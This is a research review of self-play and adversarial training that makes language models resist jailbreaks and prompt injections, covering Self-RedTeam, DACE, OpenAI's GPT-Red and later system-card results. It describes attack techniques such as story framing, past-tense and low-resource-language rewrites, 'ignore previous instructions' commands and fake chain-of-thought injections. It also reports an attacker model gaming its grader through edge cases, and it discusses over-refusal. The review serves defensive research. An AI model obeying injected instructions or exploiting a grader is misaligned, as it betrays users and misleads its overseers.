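*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) updates the target at every step, rather than only a few times as Active Attacks does. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The self-play is on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's later work with GPT-Red.

The attacker takes a plain request from WildJailbreak, either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to look like a jailbreak without changing its intent. The defender answers, and the classifier WildGuard labels the exchange. The defender gets a reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and the attacker gets the opposite reward. The attacker therefore also gets a reward when the defender refuses a harmless prompt, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.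 Both roles generate private reasoning before their output.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and keep the defender at the lowest possible score. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

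Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show training reaches that point. The proof also assumes the attacker can switch to any prompt that works, but a collapsed attacker never finds most such prompts.

#### Attack diversity

Training both the attacker and the defender reduces collapse. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's attacker with one trained against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each into the 35 main tactics from the WildTeaming project. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic, burying the request in a detailed story, in 86.3% of its attacks. Self-RedTeam's attacker used its most common tactic in 29.8%.

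They also calculated an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits of the distribution of tactics. An attacker that used four tactics equally often would have an $H$ of 2 and an effective number of 4. The effective number was 4.6 for Self-RedTeam and 1.9 for the other attacker.

Self-RedTeam's attacks still cover a narrow range. Five tactics made up 99% of them, and nearly all reframe or soften the request in ordinary language. Measured by embedding distance, a Llama attacker's output was only 3.7% more varied after training than before. Self-play seems to have preserved variety more than it increased it.

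#### Comparison with a defender trained on static data

Liu and colleagues also trained a defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. In the main comparison, both methods included extra fine-tuning on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The over-refusal figures in the table come from WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that are written to look like jailbreaks.

| Model | WildJailbreak ASR, static | Self-play | DAN ASR, static | Self-play | Over-refusal, static | Self-play |
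|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 45.2% | 39.6% | 10.6% | 19.4% |

Self-play lowered ASR for every model on WildJailbreak, the collection that supplied the seed requests, but slightly increased over-refusal for most of them. On DAN templates, it made no real difference for the four models that started with safety training. Results for those four models also changed little on HarmBench's collection of ready-made attacks, which includes optimised suffixes, ranging from 2.0 points better to 0.7 points worse.

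Without the conversation data, self-play beat static training on DAN by 6 to 8 points on the Qwen models, but did 5 points worse on Llama. Both methods also made the models much worse at ordinary conversation, so few developers would want this version.

The static defender apparently trained only on plain requests. The WildTeaming experiments showed that training on plain requests alone protects far less well against WildJailbreak's jailbreaks than training that also includes a fixed set of jailbreaks. Self-play's advantage could therefore come largely from training on disguised requests, whether or not the attacker adapts. Self-play also had 50% more training samples. A fairer test would save all the attacks from a self-play run and train a new defender on them in shuffled order.

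The private reasoning reduced over-refusal. After self-play without it, Llama-3.1-8B refused 47% of the harmless prompts styled as jailbreaks, compared with 15% when the model reasoned first and 6% when the conversation data was also added.

The only multi-turn test used X-Teaming, an automated attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns. Self-RedTeam had trained on single prompts, so it had not seen this family of attacks. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 76% to 66% on the 14-billion-parameter one. The test used only 50 harmful requests, so these are drops of four and five requests. Liu and colleagues compared the results only with the original models, not with the static defender.

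### Forgetting, and replay of past failures

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DACE* that training an attacker and a defender together can still let the attacker collapse onto a few strategies and the defender forget how to resist earlier attacks once the attacker moves on.

Their evidence for collapse comes from MAGIC, an earlier 2026 system by many of the same researchers that alternates between training an attacker and a separate defender. Halfway through training, MAGIC's attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time against four chat models it had not trained against. By the end, its success rate had fallen to 14.3%, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. A defender learns little from an attacker that fails this often.

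Replay is meant to deal with forgetting. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, have one model play both roles, as in Self-RedTeam, and store the prompts that beat the defender. They choose which to replay by the priority

$$(1 - \bar r) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n + 1}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the defender's latest reward on the prompt, $n$ is how often the prompt has come up for replay, $N$ is the number of prompts in the pool, and $c$ is a constant. Prompts that still beat the defender score high on the first term, and rarely tested ones on the second. Once the defender's reward reaches a threshold, the prompt leaves the pool.

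After this training, six known attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B between 1.3% and 3.0% of the time, compared with between 38.6% and 94.5% without a defence. At least one of them, the optimised-suffix attack GCG, probably belongs to a family not seen in training. But the comparison is between whole methods, so it doesn't isolate what replay added. The reward also covers only safety, and every training goal is harmful, so nothing in the training discourages over-refusal.

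Yu and colleagues object that this rule keeps only the latest result, so one lucky refusal can remove a dangerous attack from the pool. DACE instead counts successes $s$ and failures $f$ for each stored attack and estimates its chance of success as

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + s}{2 + s + f}$$

An attack with one success and no failures gets the same estimated success rate, 0.67, as an attack with seven successes and three failures. The first estimate is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.24 instead of 0.13. For each training batch, DACE draws a random value from each attack's range of plausible success rates and replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws. This favours attacks that usually work but sometimes selects uncertain ones, so the rule combines hardest-first selection with something like uncertainty sampling.

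All the counts shrink by 10% each round because old results are less informative about the current defender. DACE drops an attack only if it has been tested several times and its estimate is below 0.45.

### DACE's reward for covering new ground

To prevent collapse, DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 topics of harm by 10 styles, such as role-play, misspellings and appeals to authority. The attacker must name a cell before it writes. It then earns a bonus according to how much its attack evens out the archive of successful attacks:

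$$R_{\text{div}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}}{\text{largest gain any cell could give}}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the archive over the grid. Suppose the grid has three cells, holding 6, 3 and 1 attacks. A new attack in the emptiest cell raises the entropy by 0.097 and gets the full bonus of 1. One in the middle cell raises it by 0.019 and gets 0.19, and one in the fullest cell lowers it and gets nothing. Dividing the entropy gain by the largest possible gain keeps the bonus from shrinking as the archive grows. Attacks that fail get half the bonus, so exploring an empty cell gets some reward even before any attack works there.

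Unlike an embedding-based novelty reward, this reward does not increase for new wording in a crowded cell. An attacker could exploit it by naming an empty cell and writing an attack that doesn't belong there, but an independent classifier's label matched the stated cell about 95% of the time.

Over the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks fell into 88% of the cells and MAGIC's into 46%. The two methods are much closer by entropy, which was equivalent to using 32 cells equally for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. DACE evidently reached many more cells but used most of them rarely. DACE's replay pool was more even, with entropy equivalent to using about 74 cells equally. Some of this coverage comes from the variety of topics already in the seed requests.

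#### What each part contributes

Yu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one part of the method removed at a time. The second column shows the share of the grid with at least one archived attack at the end of each run. The third column shows how well attacks from about a third of the way through each run work against that run's final defender.

| Version | Grid covered | Early attacks that still work | WildJailbreak ASR | Over-refusal |
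|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| No coverage reward | 34.7% | 9.4% | 15.0% | 0.4% |
| No replay | 99.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% | 4.4% |
| No warm-up training for the attacker | 95.0% | 9.7% | 30.1% | 0.8% |
| MAGIC | | | 19.8% | 3.2% |

These results fit the two faults. Without the coverage reward, the attacker collapses to a narrow range of attacks, though the defender forgets little. The attacks stay varied when replay is removed instead, but more than three times as many early ones still work at the end. Replay added only 2 points when Yu and colleagues used it in MAGIC without the grid, perhaps because a narrow archive has too little variety for replay to help much.

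Removing the coverage reward more than doubled WildJailbreak ASR. This is a fairly clean test of variety because each batch still had 64 new and 32 replayed prompts. The result comes from a single run, but three runs of full DACE ranged only from 6.2% to 7.6%. The replay result is harder to interpret because replay also makes each batch 50% larger. Filling those 32 places with new attacks instead would show whether replayed attacks are more useful than new ones.

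A more serious problem is that Qwen3Guard both supplied the training reward and scored this table. When WildGuard judged the finished models, WildJailbreak ASR was 25.7% for DACE and 46.7% for MAGIC. With GPT-4o as the judge, it was 25.7% and 26.2%, so the 13-point advantage nearly disappeared. DACE still ranks first on most tests under either judge, as Yu and colleagues stress. But they didn't rescore the partial versions, so the benefit of the coverage reward on WildJailbreak may also depend heavily on the judge.

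Over-refusal stayed low under every judge, with the fully trained models refusing 0.6% to 4.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. That is far fewer than Gupta and colleagues' models refused after training only on jailbreaks. As in Self-RedTeam, the attacker also rewrites harmless requests, and the defender loses reward for refusing them.

### Results on attacks from outside the grid

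Yu and colleagues also tested DACE against automated attackers that were absent from training. Each attacker searched for a working attack on each of 320 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the results. TAP is a branching version of PAIR, the AutoDAN used here evolves readable prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds its own library of strategies. Each cell gives the ASR for MAGIC, then for DACE.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
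|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 13.4% / 12.2% | 6.3% / 4.1% | 16.9% / 5.6% |
| GCG | 11.3% / 10.3% | 22.8% / 7.5% | 13.4% / 2.2% |
| PAIR | 25.3% / 17.8% | 21.9% / 12.5% | 20.9% / 7.2% |
| TAP | 35.6% / 33.4% | 30.6% / 25.6% | 24.7% / 10.0% |
| AutoDAN | 24.4% / 22.2% | 18.1% / 16.3% | 20.3% / 7.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 54.7% / 42.8% | 30.3% / 22.8% | 26.6% / 22.8% |

DACE did better in every case, but each result comes from a single run. GCG is the clearest unseen family in the table, because no style in the grid resembles an optimised suffix. The gain against GCG was 15 points on Qwen2.5-14B but only one point, or three requests, on Qwen2.5-7B. The other attackers mostly rewrite requests in ordinary language, and many of their prompts are probably variants of styles in the grid. Yu and colleagues suggest that the largest gains come against attackers whose combinations of strategies resemble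 those late in training.

On Llama, DACE also cut harmful answers to plain requests by 11 points, about the same as its average cut across all six rows. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger general tendency to refuse harmful requests rather than from better recognition of disguised ones.

The grid describes only single prompts, so multi-turn attacks fall even further outside it. X-Teaming tried ten strategies on each of 158 harmful requests against Qwen2.5-7B. At least one strategy worked for 94.9% of requests on the original model, 89.9% after Self-RedTeam, 85.4% after MAGIC and 79.1% after DACE. Individual strategies worked 50.7% of the time on the original model and 37.5% after DACE. Some resistance carried over to this unseen family of attacks, but an attacker with ten tries still usually succeeded.

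These tests don't show how much the variety of styles contributed, because Yu and colleagues ran them only on complete systems. The grid would make this fairly easy to test directly. A researcher could replace every role-play attack in the training data with attacks in the other nine styles, then test on role-play. Repeating this with only three or four of those styles and the same number of prompts would show whether variety helps against a technique missing from training.

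## OpenAI's GPT-Red and training on the weaker half of its attacks

Researchers tested Self-RedTeam and DACE on models with at most 14 billion parameters. OpenAI has used self-play on a far larger scale to train an attacker called GPT-Red. According to the paper *GPT-Red*, the run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which made it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of production models from July 2026.

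OpenAI ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This is nearly the reverse of training on the hardest half. However, most of the results concern prompt injection, which is a different problem from refusing harmful requests.

### How prompt injection differs from a jailbreak

A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's rules, for example to make a chatbot reveal a secret PIN. In an indirect injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads.

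OpenAI trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by messages from the developer, messages from the user, and text returned by tools. An injection succeeds when the model obeys a lower-priority source against the intent of a higher-priority one.

An injected instruction can be ordinary. "Send this file to the following address" is fine when it comes from the user but is an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. To resist injections, a model has to track where each instruction came from, whereas resisting a jailbreak requires recognising a harmful request in disguise. Training on injections could therefore easily leave refusals unchanged.

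The right response also differs, because a model that encounters an indirect injection should ignore the planted text and finish the user's task. OpenAI rewards this behavior, so a model that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious loses reward. Refusal training doesn't penalize such overcaution by itself, so developers need to add harmless prompts.

### The self-play loop

Each round of GPT-Red's training goes roughly like this:

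1. Pick a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. Choose where the attacker may write, usually in one tool response, and give it a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a key.
3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender, see what happens and revise them.
4. Check the attack it finally submits, and give it no reward if the attack breaks the rules.
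5. Insert the attack into the defender's task and let the defender continue.
6. Reward the attacker for reaching its goal and the defender for resisting and completing the task, then update both.

Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training for useful abilities, so the range of settings grows as the company trains its models to do more.

The third step matters a great deal. In a test with an untrained attacker, repeatedly revising one attack based on the defender's responses worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

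The validity checks restrict the attacker to what a real outsider could do. For instance, it may edit a search result but not the search tool, and sometimes it has to match a file format or stay under a length limit. OpenAI enforces these rules with both ordinary programs and language models.

Refusal jailbreaks get two further checks. The first rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation. The second rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user. These checks also determine which jailbreak families enter the training data. Optimised suffixes often look like gibberish, so the second check would probably remove them. That would make them a good unseen family for testing a model trained this way.

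Some attackers still learned to exploit the scoring. In one task, the developer's rules banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation. The paper describes exploiting such edge cases as a common trick.

#### Why OpenAI used many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. To counter this, OpenAI trained it against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack, so it had to probe each one for its particular weakness. Training only the attacker gave worse results, as it did for Self-RedTeam. Attackers trained this way did well against the defender they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to collapse.

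To check that the remedy worked, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer. This shows that the attacker adapted to its opponents, but it's weaker evidence of variety, because an attacker with one trick per defender, only nine in all, would produce the same result. DACE's grid of styles measures variety more directly, though on much smaller models.

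### Frozen attackers compared with self-play

OpenAI also compared three sources of training attacks in a smaller experiment on direct injections. The defender was a smaller GPT-5 model. The first attacker was a frozen language model that wrote attacks from a prompt. The second was also frozen but could test drafts on the defender and revise them. The third trained through self-play.

The defender that trained with the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. The second attacker could already tailor each attack to the current defender, so the extra gain presumably came from what the self-play attacker had learned over many rounds.

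The choice of tests may have favoured self-play. Of the six sets of attacks in OpenAI's direct-injection suite, four came entirely from attackers OpenAI had trained, a fifth came from both trained and frozen attackers, and only TensorTrust, a set from an online game, came from people. The defender that practised against a trained attacker therefore trained on attacks more like those in most of the tests than the other two defenders did. Results on TensorTrust alone would give a fairer comparison.

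#### A curriculum that nobody planned

Kumar and colleagues sorted their examples before training, whereas in self-play an easy-to-hard order develops without sorting. GPT-Red's early attacks were crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Once the defenders resisted those, GPT-Red's success rate dipped before it found more elaborate attacks. One later strategy, the "fake chain of thought", plants text that imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes it for its own.

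The attacker didn't seem to lose its earlier skills. Later versions were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, including old ones. MAGIC's attacker, by contrast, got worse over training, though the two systems also differ in almost every other way.

The paper calls the progression a useful curriculum. That's plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the attacks' order from that of their quality. Like the Self-RedTeam comparison, it has no shuffled-order control.

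### Training on the weaker half

OpenAI ran each attack several times against a defender model and calculated its average success rate, which is the equivalent of the harmful rate for injections. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the half of the attacks with the lower success rates and used the other half as a test.

OpenAI split the attacks by strength to test whether a model could resist stronger attacks than those it had trained on, not to find the best training set. A random split would have produced two halves of about equal strength, so a model could have done well on the test half without resisting anything stronger than it had seen in training.

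By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in this set and in each of two other kinds of held-out set, with a best result of 89%. Training on weaker attacks therefore gives considerable protection against stronger ones, so a pool of mostly mediocre attacks can still be useful for training.

OpenAI reports no model trained on the stronger half or on a random half, so its results don't show whether the weaker half was a good choice. GPT-5.6 might have resisted far more attacks with either, or slightly fewer, and there are reasonable arguments both ways.

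Stronger attacks expose more failures, which is a reason to train on them, but an attack that works nearly every time leaves reinforcement learning few good outcomes to reinforce. Grading errors are another reason for caution. An attack that fools the grader looks like one that always works, so ranking by success rate puts it in the stronger half. According to the paper, ambiguous tasks and noisy labels also sometimes make a perfect score impossible. If such cases collect in the stronger half, training on it would teach the model some wrong behaviour, and testing on it would make GPT-5.6 look less robust than it is.

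The two halves may also differ less than they appear to. Suppose every attack in a pool truly works 50% of the time and each gets four trials. The top half would average a 69% success rate and the bottom half 31% through luck alone. More trials would shrink this gap, but the paper gives the number only as "multiple". Results against a single defender are also an imperfect measure of an attack's strength, since Chang and colleagues found that even models trained on the same data are vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

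"Weaker" is also relative to the pool of attacks. Most of the jailbreaks in the easier half of Gupta and colleagues' pool rarely worked. GPT-Red was trained specifically to produce successful attacks, so the weaker half of its output could easily contain attacks that work fairly often. The GPT-Red result therefore doesn't imply that training on the easy half of WildJailbreak would be enough.

A direct comparison would set aside some strong attacks for testing. It would then train one model on the stronger half of the remaining attacks, one on the weaker half and one on a random half. Without this held-out set, the model trained on strong attacks would be tested on its own training data.

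The paper describes the two halves as coming from the same distribution, and the test attacks are held-out prompts from the same attacker. Some elaborate techniques could be rare in training if they are concentrated in the stronger half, but the split doesn't deliberately remove any technique.

### New settings and outside attackers

OpenAI also withheld one dataset from each type of task, such as web search or function calling, and every attack on agentic coding, where a model works on software with access to files and other tools. These are the other sets in the 50–89% range.

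Holding out all of agentic coding is a demanding test of whether robustness carries over to new kinds of work. It doesn't necessarily test whether robustness carries over to new attack families, which are defined by how an attack works, because the same family can appear in several settings. A fake chain of thought can go into a web page or a code repository, and GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist it from the web pages. The experiment resembles holding out a topic of harm while keeping every jailbreak technique in training.

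In another test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a 2025 public competition on indirect prompt injection. It could try drafts on each model and revise them. Its attack success rate fell with each GPT release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This is a stronger test than replaying stored attacks because the attacker adapts to the finished model, but the same attacker supplied the training data.

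OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* reports that it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of those scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The human attacks were the least like what GPT-5.6 was trained on, but none worked when OpenAI replayed them against GPT-5.6, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. People had written these attacks against older models, so this doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would do against people who could study it.

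The clearest gain against a known technique was on fake chains of thought. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of direct injections that used them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The technique was hardly new to GPT-5.6, because an earlier version of GPT-Red had discovered it and OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from such systems for several releases. Many other things also changed between the two models.

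Tests on OpenAI's next flagship model allow a rough comparison between robustness to GPT-Red and robustness to outside attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about 18 times fewer attacks succeeded. The security company Gray Swan tested the same model on 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work was 8.5%, about a third of the 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model.

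The two tests use different scenarios and count attempts differently. Still, the gain was much larger against the kind of attacker OpenAI trains with. Robustness extended to outside attacks, but a developer who measured it only with an in-house attacker would probably overestimate it.

### Missing figures on over-refusal

The *GPT-Red* paper lists over-refusal among the things OpenAI measured, but gives no figures for it in the results or the appendices. In the announcement, OpenAI says that normal capabilities were unaffected and that it ran dedicated over-refusal tests, but it gives no figures for those tests there either.

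The reward for finishing the original task makes blanket refusal unlikely, but a model could still learn to ignore every instruction in a file. A coding agent built on it would then fail when a user asks it to install a program by following the setup guide. Such requests are the equivalent of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, on which Gupta and colleagues' models did so badly. Results on these requests would show whether GPT-5.6 learned to judge the source of an instruction or merely to distrust anything that looks like one.

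### Whether the gains reached refusals

OpenAI built environments for refusal jailbreaks. The attacker steers a conversation towards forbidden help, in one message or over several, and a grader scores how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The defender tries to lower that score by refusing or giving a safe partial answer. But the paper reports no results for refusals and acknowledges that GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than on text-based injections.

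The system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models provide some of the missing information. The tests in this table differ from row to row, so only the changes within a row mean much.

| Model | Prompt injection | Refusing jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 91.0% resisted in search and function calling, up from 69.7% for GPT-5.4 | About the same as GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks resisted, up from 96.23% | 91.5% refused on cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
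| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | 97.13% of indirect attacks resisted | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-turn jailbreaks |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and is the most informative about transfer. GPT-5.6 became far more robust to injections but was no better than its predecessor at refusing multi-turn jailbreaks. This would be expected if a model learns to check the source of an instruction but learns little about recognising harm. OpenAI describes the jailbreak results as directional, because the test was still changing and the scores vary a lot when an attacker gets many attempts. A small improvement could therefore have gone unnoticed, but not one close to the size of the gain on injections.

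#### GPT-6 Astra and a held-out attacker

Refusals improved with the next model. OpenAI credits new training techniques for robustness but doesn't describe them in any detail, so we can't tell how it selected the attacks.

One test used a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by GPT-Red and similar attackers. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the system card, reports that the model refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks. If that figure comes from the same test, the model refused at least 83% of the held-out attacker's cyber prompts, even if all its failures were on that half.

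This is decent evidence that refusal carried over to a new attacker. But a new attacker can still use familiar techniques, and the system card doesn't describe how the two attackers differed. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also favors the newer model, because the attackers wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, which were therefore bound to do poorly.

The multi-turn test avoids that problem because its attackers respond to whichever model they face. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and says they were "quite different from the attackers used for training," so of the tests OpenAI has disclosed, this one comes closest to measuring refusals on an unseen family of attacks. Given n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. A model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would pass a 100-attempt test only 37% of the time.

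GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI also reports that it was safer on harmful requests and less likely to refuse legitimate ones, including requests on sensitive topics. The card doesn't mention harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks.

A month later, the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. OpenAI had updated the two models' safety training data on cyberattacks, biological threats and violence, so their refusal gains followed training against misuse as well as injections.

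#### A setback with GPT-6.2

After this improvement, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in both GPT-6.2 models and responded by adjusting where the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the problem as partly mitigated.

Moving the refusal boundary is different from making a model better at recognizing disguised harmful requests. If the new boundary is stricter, some of the recovered safety may come from refusing more harmless requests near it, much as in the hardest-half experiment. Comparing the models at the same over-refusal rate would show how much of the recovery came from this.

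### Automated attackers in routine training

OpenAI has used automated attacks from forerunners of GPT-Red in building every production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The company keeps GPT-Red itself internal because its training made it good at causing harm.

The company also runs automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips for this before releasing GPT-5.6. When it finds a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, fixes the weakness and tests again. It also tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Like replay in DACE, this addresses forgetting, but it tests for forgetting instead of adding training.

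The *GPT-Red* paper cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training with reinforcement learning. It groups a 2025 study on defending Google's Gemini with earlier projects that either used prompted attackers or trained attackers on narrow goals in few environments. It argues that the usual collections of attacks are too small, so models overfit to the patterns in them.

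## Generating prompts to cover the whole input distribution

Hu and colleagues give a mathematical version of OpenAI's complaint that the usual collections of attacks are too small. They argue that adversarially trained models stay fragile because their training prompts cover too little of what people might write. They sample new prompts from a language model instead of choosing among existing ones. This works well against attacks sampled in the same way, but they never test it on past-tense requests or requests in another language, the two failures that motivated the work.

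### Failures on simple rewording

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. It tried up to 20 rewrites of each request and counted a success if any of them drew a harmful answer. The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for the original requests to 88%, and a single rewrite was enough 57% of the time. Under a stricter judge, the success rate with up to 20 rewrites was 65%, compared with 1% for optimised suffixes reused from another model.

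Adversarial training against GCG suffixes did not protect R2D2 from past-tense rewrites, which raised the attack success rate from 23% to 98%. GCG suffixes themselves failed on all 40 requests when *MIXAT* (2025) tested the model. Future-tense rewrites worked less often on most models, so models may treat questions about history as more innocent. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which attacks models that handle images, found that changing only the verbs works much less well than a full rewrite, so the historical framing seems to matter as well as the grammar.

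Refusal training has also been weaker in some languages, though this gap has narrowed. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an early result in which translating requests into languages with little online text bypassed GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for widely used languages. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models on 47 requests translated into four African languages. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo had given harmful answers to 83% of requests in Kiswahili.

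Multi-turn attacks in Kiswahili still succeeded between 42% and 71% of the time, but they succeeded more often in English, so the language was probably not the main cause. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the improvement on single requests to changes in the models' safeguards, but they don't say whether developers achieved it by adding translated prompts to the training data.

### Empirical and population robust risk

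Hu and colleagues explain these failures with two averages. For a prompt $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, the robust loss is the worst loss that any allowed change $\delta$ to the prompt can cause:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

Here the change is a small shift in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model. The population robust risk averages this loss over the true distribution $q$ of prompts and answers, and the empirical robust risk averages it over a training set $D$:

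$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big], \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)$$

A developer wants a low population risk but can compute only the empirical one, and even that only roughly, because the search for the worst $\delta$ may miss it. Let $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ be the average loss under the changes that the search actually finds. The total gap then has two parts:

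$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} - \hat{\mathcal{R}} = \underbrace{(\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{too few prompts}} + \underbrace{(\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}} - \hat{\mathcal{R}})}_{\text{weak perturbations}}$$

Suppose people send four types of harmful prompt equally often: plain, role-play, past-tense and translated. The training set has only the first two. A weak search for perturbations finds a loss of 0.1 on both, though the true worst-case loss nearby is 0.3. On the two missing types, the worst-case loss is 0.9. The population risk is then 0.6, the empirical risk 0.3 and the measured loss 0.1. Missing prompts account for 0.3 of the 0.5 gap between population risk and measured loss, and weak perturbations account for the other 0.2.

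A perfect search might let the developer train the loss on the first two types down to zero. The population risk would still be 0.45, because half of all prompts would still have a loss of 0.9. If the developer instead kept the weak search and added the two missing types, the loss on every type could fall to 0.3, and so could the population risk. The example assumes that training on one type doesn't lower the loss on the others. If it did, leaving types out would do less harm, but this effect seems to be small for past-tense requests.

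### Sampling prompts for a given answer

An ordinary chat model predicts an answer from a prompt, but a diffusion language model learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so it can also generate prompts that might have led to a given answer. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that this method needs no attack-specific training and no access to the target model's weights.

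Hu and colleagues call their method distributional adversarial training, or DAT. It has five steps:

1. Take 100 harmful requests from the training split of HarmBench, each with the opening of a harmful answer.
2. Sample 1,000 prompts for each answer from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model.
3. Send the prompts to the target model, score its answers for harm, and keep the 16 highest-scoring prompts per request.
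4. For each of the 1,600 remaining prompts, search for a shift in the embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely.
5. Train the model to make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely, while a penalty on ordinary conversations keeps it close to the original model.

The last two steps are continuous adversarial training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* introduced a version of it that needs much less compute than searching for actual words at every training step. The third step keeps the hardest 1.6% of candidates from a generated pool.

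#### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that if the generator's prompts resemble real ones closely enough, the risk on generated prompts, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$, is close to the population risk:

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, and both risks cover only harmful answers. For each such answer, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to the same set of prompts. Its average over harmful answers is at most $\varepsilon$. Moving a share of probability from one prompt to another changes the average loss by at most $2M$ times that share, so averaging over the answers gives the bound.

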